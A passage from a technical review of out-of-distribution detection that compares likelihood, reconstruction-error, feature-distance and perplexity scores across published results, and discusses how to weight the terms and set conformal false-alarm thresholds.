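| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow's likelihood | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.523 | 0.674 | 0.990 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.750 | 0.032 | 0.753 | 0.421 | 0.994 |
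| Autoencoder error + Mahalanobis | 0.949 | 0.045 | 0.718 | 0.642 | 0.993 |
| Diffusion, squared error | 0.924 | 0.402 | 0.703 | 0.863 | 0.973 |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.505 | 0.983 | 0.923 |
| Diffusion, both | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, squared error from the diffusion model still does worse than guessing. Nearly all of the success on that pair comes from the perceptual distance, LPIPS, which depends on a second network trained on other photographs. With CelebA as the outliers, squared error does better than LPIPS.

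Using several noise levels also matters. A diffusion model that reconstructed from one fixed level and used squared error reached an AUROC of only 0.378 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Using 25 levels instead of 100 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006 on average. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) also samples several noise levels to flag unfamiliar states and actions in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data.

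### The trajectory method of October 2025

The average of Graham and colleagues discards the pattern of errors across noise levels. DISC, the method in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keeps it. At each level it compares the noisy image with its denoised version in several ways:

- Mean squared error measures differences between pixels.
- LPIPS measures perceptual differences.
- The structural similarity index compares local brightness, contrast and texture.
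- Local complexity measures how stable the network's internal features are under small changes.
- Histograms of texture and frequency, compared by KL divergence, pick up fine patterns that the other measures may miss.

DISC joins all the results into one vector. An isolation forest fitted to vectors from inliers gives the outlier score. It splits the data at random and treats points it can isolate with few splits as unusual. For tables of numbers, DISC uses squared error and a check on whether reconstruction preserves the order of the features' values. DISC combines many kinds of reconstruction discrepancy, but none of them is a likelihood, so it lacks the second term of the combined score.

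With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, DISC's average AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.753 for a diffusion model using squared error alone. The Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features had an average slightly higher than DISC's, at 0.842. With ImageNet, DISC reached 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best classifier-based score. On tabular data, DISC averaged 0.86, compared with 0.84 for an isolation forest that used only the squared errors.

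DISC's main purpose is to tell kinds of outlier apart, such as images with blacked-out pixels and images of unfamiliar objects. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained on labelled examples did this with an accuracy of 0.713 using DISC's vectors, hardly better than the 0.708 it reached using the scores of all the baseline detectors together. The advantage was much larger on ImageNet, at 0.620 against 0.337.

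### Diffusion likelihoods and a second signal

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used the variational bound instead. They found that image complexity strongly affects the bound, as it does the likelihoods of flows. To correct for this, they compute a likelihood ratio from a single model's bound at different noise levels, and they report results comparable to the best methods based on generative models at the time.

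Reconstruction error has a similar weakness, which Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, express as an identity. Let P be the distribution of inliers and Q that of outliers. If the denoiser is perfect for P, the average reconstruction error of outliers minus that of inliers is

V_Q − V_P + η⁴ E_Q‖∇log p_η − ∇log q_η‖².

V_P is the average error of the best denoiser for inliers when it reconstructs inliers, and V_Q is the average error of the best denoiser for outliers when it reconstructs outliers. The densities p_η and q_η describe inliers and outliers after noise is added. The last term measures how much the gradients of log p_η and log q_η differ, and is never negative. But if outliers are much easier to denoise than inliers, V_Q − V_P can be negative enough to reverse the ranking.

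The simplest example has inliers at −1 and 1 and an outlier at 0. With heavy noise, the denoiser cannot determine which of the two values an input came from, so it returns their average, about 0. The outlier then has almost no reconstruction error, while the inliers have an error of about 1. The outlier again lies in the gap between two clusters, where the latent density of an autoencoder also failed.

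The problem can still be detected from the denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Moving the input slightly to either side of 0 changes which inlier value is more plausible, so the output changes quickly there. For a perfect denoiser, the matrix of derivatives multiplied by η² is the covariance of the possible clean inputs, which is largest where very different clean inputs are plausible.

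DUO measures this sensitivity inside the network. It pushes the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix. The final score is

γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J,

where z_R and z_J are the reconstruction error and the sensitivity as z-scores on inliers, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that also comes from inliers alone. The sensitivity is related to the curvature of the log-density, but it is not a likelihood. Javid and colleagues do report diffusion likelihoods as a baseline, so their results allow a comparison. The table gives AUROCs, with the method of Graham and colleagues in the third column.

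| Inliers vs outliers | Diffusion NLL | Reconstruction | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.897 |

The diffusion likelihood was not as badly reversed as Glow's on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it was still a poor detector. Subtracting compressed size did not help, with an average of 0.576. Javid and colleagues never add the likelihood to the reconstruction error, so the experiment does not show whether that sum would work. It does show that reconstruction error can benefit from a second measurement and that sensitivity is a promising one, although the second term made the result worse on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. DUO was faster than the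 reconstruction method, at 0.28 seconds per image against 3.62.

### Distance and likelihood among a classifier's features

Many applications already have a trained classifier, whose internal features can replace pixels. The feature vector h usually comes from the layer just before the output. It tends to reflect the content of an image more than its fine texture, which could avoid part of the likelihood paradox. But a classifier may discard the information that would identify an outlier, because training only requires it to separate the known classes.

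Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found that features occupy few of the available dimensions. In the outermost of three layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the features had 512 dimensions, but a 29-dimensional subspace kept 99.5% of their variance. They project h onto such a subspace and fit a separate Gaussian to each class there, which gives a log-likelihood. An outlier can project onto a dense region, like point C above the semicircle, so they also compute the feature reconstruction error, the distance between h and its reconstruction from the subspace.

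They used both ordinary PCA and kernel PCA, which can follow curved manifolds. These are AUROCs with SVHN as the outliers:

| Inliers and layer | Likelihood, PCA | Error, PCA | Likelihood, kernel PCA | Error, kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outermost | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 0.888 | 0.485 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10, deepest | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
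| CIFAR-100, second deepest | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.958 |

In the middle layer, the distance from a flat subspace was no better than guessing, while the distance from a curved one worked well. A poor distance term may therefore reflect a poor model of the manifold. Ndiour and colleagues call the two scores complementary by design but leave combining them to future work. They also used images from another dataset as outliers when choosing the subspace settings, so the results depend partly on outlier data.

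The likelihood here is a proper probability density over features, so two images with the same features get the same score even if one of them is just noise.

### Energy in place of a likelihood

Other methods take the second term from the classifier's output. A classifier with C classes produces C numbers called logits, f₁(x), …, f_C(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The energy score is

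E(x) = −L(x), with L(x) = log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_C(x)).

The energy E(x) is high when all the logits are low, meaning that the input resembles none of the known classes. E would be the NLL, up to a constant, under a density proportional to exp(−E(x)), but ordinary classifier training does not fit that density to the data. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes its energy but not its class probabilities or the training loss. The methods below therefore use energy as a substitute for a likelihood, and the derivation for Gaussian noise does not determine how to weight it against distance.

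Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine energy with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the principal subspace. They shift the origin of feature space so that the logits need no constant term, find the subspace with an eigendecomposition of the training features, and take the length ρ of the residual. They then treat αρ as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class, with

α = (average largest logit)/(average residual length)

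on training images. The softmax probability of the virtual class is the outlier score:

exp(αρ)/(exp(αρ) + exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_C(x)).

The simpler score αρ − L(x), which equals E(x) + αρ, is an increasing function of this probability, so it ranks inputs the same way. ViM is therefore a weighted sum of energy and distance, with α as the weight on distance, although it uses the length of the residual rather than its square. On ImageNet with the BiT network, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four sets of outliers, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

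Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined why the residual often fails by itself. If μ is the mean feature vector and θ the angle between h − μ and the subspace, then

reconstruction error = ‖h − μ‖ sin θ.

Outliers usually have a larger angle, as expected, but inliers have longer feature vectors, and the two effects can cancel. Suppose an inlier has length 20 and an angle of 20°, and an outlier has length 14 and an angle of 30°. Their errors are 6.8 and 7.0, almost the same, although the angles differ clearly. Guan and colleagues divide the error by ‖h‖ to get a normalized error r, and then multiply. With high values meaning OOD, their score is

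−(1 − r(x)) L(x) = E(x) + r(x) L(x).

They chose a product partly to avoid a separate weight, but the distance on the right-hand side is still weighted by L(x), which varies from image to image. Adding a constant to every logit would change this weight and possibly the ranking, without changing the classifier's predictions.

They compared the scores on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. ReAct, in the last two rows, limits unusually large features before computing the energy.

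| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| ViM | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.967 | 0.858 |
| Energy with normalized error | 0.911 | 0.876 | 0.840 | 0.926 | 0.888 |
| ReAct | 0.962 | 0.942 | 0.916 | 0.898 | 0.930 |
| ReAct with normalized error | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.958 |

The normalized error improved detection on every set of outliers, especially textures. ViM did extremely well on textures but worse than energy on the other three sets, so its advantage with BiT did not hold for this network. This may be because inliers have longer feature vectors and ViM does not normalize its residual. With the smaller MobileNet classifier, ViM's average fell to 0.772, compared with 0.849 for energy. Comparing energy with and without the error is most useful here because the classifier stays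 fixed and only the score changes.

### Pixel reconstruction measured in feature space

Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ*, reconstruct the image itself with an autoencoder but measure the error with a classifier. Both the image and its reconstruction go through the classifier, and the error is the squared Mahalanobis distance between their features:

(h(x) − h(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − h(x̂)).

Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. The second term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from h(x) to the nearest class mean, which is twice the NLL under that class's Gaussian, apart from a constant. Both terms are now in the same units, so adding them is a reasonable start.

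On CIFAR-10, the nearest-class distance had an average AUROC of 0.902 over nine sets of outliers, the transformed reconstruction error had 0.754, and their sum had 0.908. Two other changes each raised the AUROC more than adding the reconstruction error did. The autoencoder reconstructed simple outliers too well, so Jiang and colleagues halved the reconstruction term for images whose compressed size was in the normal range of the training data. This gave unusually simple or complex images relatively higher scores and raised the AUROC to 0.923. Adjusting each input slightly before scoring raised it to 0.934.

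A second version, with a retrained classifier and Euclidean distances, showed a similar pattern: 0.972 for the class distance, 0.591 for the reconstruction error and 0.975 for their sum. Thus the reconstruction error added a little information even where it was a weak detector.

READ performs worst when the outliers are similar in complexity to the inliers. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.871 for energy. With the datasets swapped, energy reached 0.772 and the results table lists 0.693 for READ. The READ value is probably a typo for 0.593, because the reported average is correct only with that number.

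### Perplexity and embedding distance in language models

A language model gives a likelihood directly, because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token. In a model that summarises or translates, perplexity usually measures how probable the output is given the input, not how probable the input is. A model trained to summarise BBC articles sometimes responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can have a low perplexity even when the article is unfamiliar and the summary is useless.

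Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, paired perplexity with a distance in embedding space. They average the network's final hidden vectors over all tokens, fit a Gaussian to these averages on training data, and compute a new text's squared Mahalanobis distance from it, separately for inputs and outputs. A relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of web text. This relative distance, like the complexity correction for images, is a likelihood ratio against a general background model.

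The results below are AUROCs for the summarisation model, using embeddings of the output.

| Outliers | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

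In translation, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.343 and 0.657. The relative distance did much better on most datasets but failed on legal texts, where its AUROC was 0.355 for output embeddings. Those texts shared many words with the training data.

Ren and colleagues combine perplexity with embedding distance for a different task, selective generation, in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor. Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar inputs, and adding embedding distance helped a lot on unfamiliar ones. This is evidence that the scores complement each other in predicting quality, but only indirect evidence for adding them in OOD detection.

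The embedding distance also differs from the distance term of the combined score because, as with flat data, a Mahalanobis distance over the full space already includes both the distance and likelihood terms. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that a single Gaussian is a poor fit for text generation because the embeddings form several clusters.

Later work on perplexity has mixed results. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements correlated strongly with how often their word sequences occurred in the training corpus of OLMo, an open language model. This supports using perplexity as a measure of familiarity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of a model saved during training and found that the version most accurate on unfamiliar data had one of the worst perplexities on it. That result concerns the choice between models, but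 it shows that perplexity also depends on how confident a model is.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) uses both perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance of internal activations to flag unfamiliar conversations. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares the two on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with its training corpus as the inliers. Perplexity had the higher average AUROC over five kinds of text (0.776 against 0.678), whereas Mahalanobis distance did better for summarisation. One likely reason for the difference is that perplexity in this test measures the input text itself. The paper's own method, which replaces the plain average of token embeddings with attention pooling, reached 0.867. Mahalanobis distance beat perplexity only on a set of reports, by 0.547 to 0.483. However, the possible gain from adding the two scores depends on whether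 they miss the same texts, which AUROCs alone don't show.

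## Choosing the weight, the scale and the threshold

Choosing λ requires both terms to be in the same units. Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension and reconstruction errors as averages over pixel values, but the weight 1/(2σ²) from the flat case applies to totals in nats.

### Bits, nats and averages

A colour image of 3,072 numbers might have an NLL of 3.5 bits per dimension and a mean squared error of 0.004, since Razavi and colleagues report values of about this size for flows trained on face photographs. One bit is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so the total NLL is 3.5 × 3,072 × 0.693, or about 7,450 nats. The squared errors add up to 0.004 × 3,072 = 12.3. If σ² is also 0.004, dividing this sum by 2σ² gives 1,536 nats.

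| Quantity | Total for the image | Average per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 7,450 nats | 2.43 nats, or 3.5 bits |
| Squared error | 12.3 | 0.004 |
| Squared error divided by 2σ² | 1,536 nats | 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits |

Both terms can come from either column, as long as it is the same one, because dividing the whole score by 3,072 does not change any ranking. Taking one term from each column changes the weight by a factor of 3,072. An outlier with ten times the squared error should score 13,824 nats higher than this image on the distance term. If the distance is an average and the NLL a total, the difference is only 4.5 nats, negligible next to NLLs in the thousands. If the distance is a total and the NLL an average, the score depends almost entirely on distance.

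Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, point out that many implementations of variational autoencoders average the squared error and the KL term over their dimensions when they should sum them. The input and the code have different numbers of dimensions, so averaging changes the balance between the terms. People who tune the balance by hand may never notice, because tuning compensates for the error, but computing the weight from the residual variance does not.

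Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every squared error by 65,025. The residual variance grows by the same factor, so a weight of 1/(2σ²) adapts automatically, but a hand-picked λ would have to be changed. The NLL of every image also rises by the same constant.

Razavi and colleagues' code presumably uses the NLL in bits per dimension, which would also match their penalty, since the penalty is an average over pixel values. In that case, the Gaussian weight on the mean squared error is 1/(2σ² log 2), or about 0.72/σ².

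### Fitting the residual variance

As noted earlier, the σ² that fits a variational autoencoder best is its mean squared error (MSE) per dimension. Rybkin and colleagues get this result by minimising the part of the loss that depends on σ:

D log σ + D × MSE/(2σ²).

With σ² = MSE, the weighted distance averages exactly D/2 over the data used for the fit, however good the reconstructions are. The 1,536 nats above come from this average.

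During training they recompute σ² from each batch, and for testing they keep a running average. This worked better than learning σ² by gradient descent. A single shared variance also worked better than a separate one for each pixel, which was prone to numerical instability. (They equate the usual factor β on the KL term with σ² = β/2, but their own two loss functions imply σ² = β.)

They also describe a version with a separate variance for each image, which would be risky in a detector. If σ² is the image's own mean squared error, the second term of the loss is D/2 for every image, and distance affects the score only through D log σ. Multiplying the squared error by ten then adds about 3,540 nats instead of 13,824. Dropping D log σ as a constant, which is correct for a shared variance, would remove distance from the score.

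Rybkin and colleagues judged their models by likelihood and the quality of generated images, so their results do not show that the fitted variance is the best weight for detecting outliers. The derivation also assumes an on-manifold NLL. An ambient NLL already includes the distance, so λ is then a practical correction for an imperfect model, and the residual variance gives only a sensible scale for it.

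### The weight in Razavi and colleagues' score

For squared error, Razavi and colleagues set λ = C/σ_mse, where C is a constant. Here σ_mse is almost certainly a variance, although the symbol looks like a standard deviation. They write the Gaussian as N(0, σ_mse), and in their other Gaussians the second entry is a variance. They also say that the variance determines the factor, and the matching formula for the Huber penalty has a squared scale, k², in the denominator.

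The units also favor dividing the squared error by the variance, because the result is a pure number, while dividing by the standard deviation leaves a result that depends on the pixel scale. The two choices give very different weights. At a root-mean-square error of 0.1, dividing by the variance gives λ = 100C, and dividing by the standard deviation gives 10C. At an error of 0.02, the two values are 2,500C and 50C.

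For the Huber penalty H, they fit a density proportional to exp(−H(e)/k²) to the pixel errors e. It has a Gaussian core, for errors smaller than δ, and exponential tails. To make it integrate to 1, they divide it by

Z = √(2π) k (2Φ(δ/k) − 1) + (2k²/δ) exp(−δ²/(2k²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first part of Z comes from the core and the second from the tails. The best k for N errors minimises

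N log Z + (H(e₁) + … + H(e_N))/k².

No formula gives the minimum, so they use Newton's method, which repeatedly subtracts the ratio of the first derivative to the second from the current estimate. At the minimum, the average of H/k² equals (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of the fitted density that lies in the tails. The weighted penalty therefore averages between 0.5 and 1 nat per dimension, close to the 0.5 for squared error. Because H already contains the factor ½, C = 1 gives the likelihood-based weight for the Huber penalty, while plain squared error needs C = ½.

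The variance of this density is close to k² when δ is much larger than k, and about 2.24k² when δ equals k. Razavi and colleagues call k² the variance in one place and proportional to the variance in another, but neither description is exact when δ is fixed. The weight should still use k² rather than the variance, because k² appears in the log-density.

Razavi and colleagues say their experiments show that C is insensitive to errors with both penalties, and they call the method parameter-free. But their result tables compare penalties and manifold dimensions, not values of C. The claim cannot hold for every C, since a value near zero leaves only the NLL and a very large one leaves only the distance. It may hold over a moderate range. Users also have to choose δ and the manifold dimension. Training uses λ = 1, and Razavi and colleagues suggest using the variance-based weight there too in future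 work.

### When one term drowns out the other

Even the correct likelihood-based weight can make a poor detector. In the flat example with 3,072 dimensions and a 30-dimensional manifold, noise in the distance term hid an outlier that was unusual only in its likelihood.

Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* that in a plain sum, larger scores can overwhelm smaller ones even if the larger ones are less informative. The usual remedy is to bring the terms to a common scale using only inliers. Denouden and colleagues divide each term by its standard deviation. CSI, a detector that Reehorst and Schniter try to improve on, divides each of several scores by its training mean. ViM's α is a ratio of means, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes as matching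 the scale of the residual to that of the largest logit.

Weights based on the terms' means can differ greatly from weights based on their standard deviations. In the flat example, the distance term has a mean of 1,521 and a standard deviation of 39, while the likelihood term has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.9. The table shows how much the sum rises, in its own standard deviations, for two outliers, each eight standard deviations too high on one term and average on the other. The relative weight multiplies the distance after it is divided by 2σ².

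| Rule | Relative weight | Unusual likelihood only | Unusual distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based | 1 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Equal standard deviations | 0.099 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Equal means | 0.0099 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

Scaling the two terms to have equal standard deviations treats both kinds of outlier alike, though it makes each somewhat harder to detect. Scaling them to have equal means gives the distance term too little influence, nearly the reverse of the original problem, because that term varies little compared with its mean. Equal standard deviations are therefore the safer choice when nobody knows which kind of outlier to expect. Subtracting the means as well turns the terms into z-scores but does not change how the inputs rank.

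The likelihood-based weight treats the errors in all 3,042 directions as independent, but in real residuals they are often related. An autoencoder that blurs an edge, for example, makes related errors in many neighbouring pixels. As an extreme case, suppose the errors are identical within blocks of four by four pixels and across the three colours. Each block contains 48 copies of the same error, so the image has only 64 independent errors. The correct distance term would average 32 nats, whereas the usual formula gives 1,536. Standardizing corrects for this without a model of the correlations, because it uses the actual variation of the total from image to image.

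### Percentile ranks

When a term has a long tail, a few badly reconstructed inliers can inflate its standard deviation and so shrink its weight for every input. Using ranks avoids this problem. Reehorst and Schniter find the fraction of training inliers whose score is at or below the new input's score, then convert that fraction into the standard normal value at the same percentile. A score at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96 whatever the shape of the original distribution. Every term then has roughly the same distribution among inliers.

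Ranks, however, discard how far an input lies beyond the reference data. With 1,000 reference inliers, an input that scores above all of them has rank 1,000 out of 1,001, which converts to a normal score of 3.09 no matter how far above them it is. Suppose a detector adds two such normal scores, one for distance and one for likelihood, and allows 1% false alarms. If the two are independent, the threshold is 3.29, so an input with an average likelihood passes as an inlier however far it lies from the manifold. With 10,000 reference inliers, the maximum rises to 3.72, and the detector rejects such an input if it lies farther from the manifold than all of them.

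The ranks in *HYBOOD* (Lee, Ahn and Choe, 2025) lose information in the same way. HYBOOD is a normalizing flow with a small classifier attached. To compare kinds of image corruption, such as fog or noise, Lee and colleagues add up ranks for the Wasserstein distance between the latent codes of training and corrupted images, the mutual information between those codes, and image complexity. Each rank has a weight, which is 1 in their worked example. Among corruptions of handwritten digits, fog has ranks 5, 4 and 1 and comes first with the lowest total, 10. Impulse noise has ranks 1, 3 and 9 and a total of 13, although its Wasserstein distance is about 3.5 times that of fog.

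### Weights tuned on outliers

With labelled outliers, one could choose the λ that best separates them from inliers. HYBOOD does not learn weights for its terms in this way. Lee and colleagues train it only on inliers, and their sum ranks types of corruption, not single inputs. However, they say they chose its other settings heuristically to improve the separation of outliers, so knowledge of the outliers may have influenced those settings.

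A clearer case comes from Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*. They use the small rounding errors that occur when a computer inverts a normalizing flow, which tend to be larger for unfamiliar images. To amplify them, they shift the latent code before inverting it. If the code has length r and D numbers, the size of the shift is

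λ((r − √D)/√D)².

Typical codes have a length close to √D and hardly move. Here λ controls the influence of the latent density, not of the distance.

Osada and colleagues chose λ by its AUROC on two sets of outliers that also count towards their final results: faces from CelebA, and images that an attack called PGD had altered slightly to fool a classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, this overlap hardly matters, because the AUROC for any given set of outliers varies by at most 0.01 across the values of λ they tried from 10 to 100. With TinyImageNet as the inliers, raising λ from 10 to 100 lifts the AUROC for faces from 0.800 to 0.956. Raising it further to 500 lifts that AUROC to 0.984 but lowers the one for altered images from 0.950 to 0.925, so the best weight depends on the type of outlier.

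Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that the outliers a detector meets in use may differ from those it was trained on. They proposed evaluating detectors with three datasets: one of inliers, one of outliers for tuning, and a different set of outliers for testing. This gives a less biased estimate of performance, but the detector still depends on the outliers used for tuning.

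Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, measured this dependence by tuning several recent detectors on each of the outlier sets that a standard benchmark provides for tuning. The share of outliers or inliers that a detector misclassified varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change.

Synthetic outliers are an alternative. Mondal and colleagues tested images of pure Gaussian noise and inliers with small adversarial changes. Neither was consistently better, and the results varied considerably with the noise level, which other papers had apparently picked by hand. Pure noise also lies far from any manifold of photographs, so tuning a combined score on it gives little information about how well the score detects outliers close to the manifold.

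Their own method makes outliers from the training classes:

1. Pick a few classes at random, remove them, and train a new classifier on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as outliers for that classifier.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the detector settings with the lowest average loss over all of them.
4. Apply those settings to the original classifier.

They also choose how many classes to remove, by recomputing the loss on new samples. The printed formula selects the number with the highest loss, but it must be meant to select the lowest. This method consistently beat tuning on synthetic outliers for detectors with many settings, but all the tuning methods performed about equally well for detectors with few. A combined score with a single λ has few settings, so it may gain too little to justify training many extra networks. The method also needs class labels, and with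 a flow or an autoencoder, each repetition would require retraining the density model. Removed classes resemble the remaining ones in style and source, so a λ tuned on them may not suit very different outliers.

### A threshold from 1,000 inliers

With the score fixed, the threshold can come from a calibration set, which consists of inliers that played no part in training. The simplest choice is a quantile of their scores. Conformal prediction is a slightly more careful version with an exact guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the formula for scores that are low for outliers. With high scores for outliers, it becomes

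p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above score(x))/(n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. The detector flags x if p(x) is at most the permitted false-alarm rate α.

For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, x is flagged if at most 49 calibration scores are at or above its own, so the threshold is the 50th highest calibration score. An input with 12 calibration scores at or above its own has a p-value of 13/1,001, or 1.3%, and is flagged. An input with 80 has a p-value of 8.1% and is not flagged.

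The guarantee holds because, if x is an inlier, it and the 1,000 calibration inputs are 1,001 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that x is among the top 50 is therefore 50/1,001, or 4.995%. This is true for any score with any λ, even if the model behind it is poor, as long as nobody used the calibration set to design the score. The p-value is always at least 1/1,001, so this calibration set cannot support a false-alarm rate below about 0.1%.

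The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. Bates and colleagues stress that an unlucky set can raise the rate for all future inputs. If scores have no ties, the actual rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold. For ℓ = 50 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and the rate exceeds 5% in almost half of all calibration sets.

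Reehorst and Schniter lower the risk with a stricter threshold. They search for the largest ℓ that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability. The table applies their rule with α = 5% and a probability of 90%.

| Calibration inliers | Usual rank ℓ | Central 90% of false-alarm rates | Stricter rank ℓ | Average rate with the stricter rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.0% to 8.9% | 2 | 2.0% |
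| 1,000 | 50 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 41 | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 472 | 4.7% |

The extra safety lets only slightly more outliers through when there are 1,000 calibration inliers. With 100, the detector has to use the second-highest score as its threshold, which lets many more outliers through.

This rule covers one value of α fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that are valid for every threshold at once, with high probability over the calibration set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) compares several such corrections and finds that one based on Monte Carlo simulation gives tighter bounds than the other two that have guarantees for finite calibration sets. These corrections are useful for examining the whole curve of detections against false alarms before choosing a threshold.

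### What the false-alarm rate leaves open

None of these guarantees covers outliers. A random number generator calibrated this way also has a 5% false-alarm rate, but it detects only 5% of outliers. A score that ranks outliers as more normal than inliers detects even fewer. This happens with the likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which tends to be higher for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images.

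In Reehorst and Schniter's experiments, detectors with the same false-alarm rate had very different detection rates. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features detected 11.7% of house numbers and 4.3% of ImageNet photographs. SupCSI, a version of CSI that uses class labels, detected 91.9% and 89.5%. It detected only 59.8% of CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the inliers more closely. Estimating a detection rate requires examples of outliers, and the estimate applies to outliers like those examples.

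Even at a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if outliers are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers and the detector catches 90% of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. If a person has to check each alarm, the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, may be a better target. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold using the p-values of a whole batch, controls this rate on average when it uses conformal p-values.

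Testing whether a batch contains any outliers takes more care, because the batch's p-values are correlated through their shared calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, can raise far too many false alarms as a result. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, the false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

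### Separate thresholds for the two terms

A detector can also flag an input when either term exceeds its own threshold, as many industrial plant monitors do. If each threshold allows 5% false alarms and the terms are independent among inliers, the total rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The total is at most 10% even if the terms are dependent, so lowering each rate to 2.5% keeps the total within 5%. With 1,000 calibration inliers, this means setting each term's threshold at its 25th highest score instead of its 50th.

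Allowing each term half of the 5% false-alarm rate is too strict if the terms tend to be high for the same inliers. If they always flagged the same inliers, the total rate would be only 2.5%, and the detector would miss outliers it could catch at 5%. A second calibration set corrects for this dependence. The detector uses the smaller of the two p-values as its score, with the threshold set so that 5% of the inliers in the second set score below it.

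*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) covers detectors that use many statistics, such as one from each layer of a network. It adjusts the thresholds on their conformal p-values so that, if the calibration set is large enough, the total false-alarm rate stays below α with high probability over the draw of that set. A weighted sum does not need this adjustment because it produces a single number, which is compared with a single threshold.

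### Training residuals that are too small

An autoencoder or a flow usually reconstructs its training data better than new inliers, so training data are a poor basis for setting the scale and the threshold. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.004 on training images and 0.005 on new inliers. With σ² = 0.004, the distance term averages 1,536 nats for training images and 1,920 for new inliers. If the residuals were independent Gaussian noise, a threshold that 5% of training images exceed would be about 1,600 nats, and the detector would flag nearly every new inlier.

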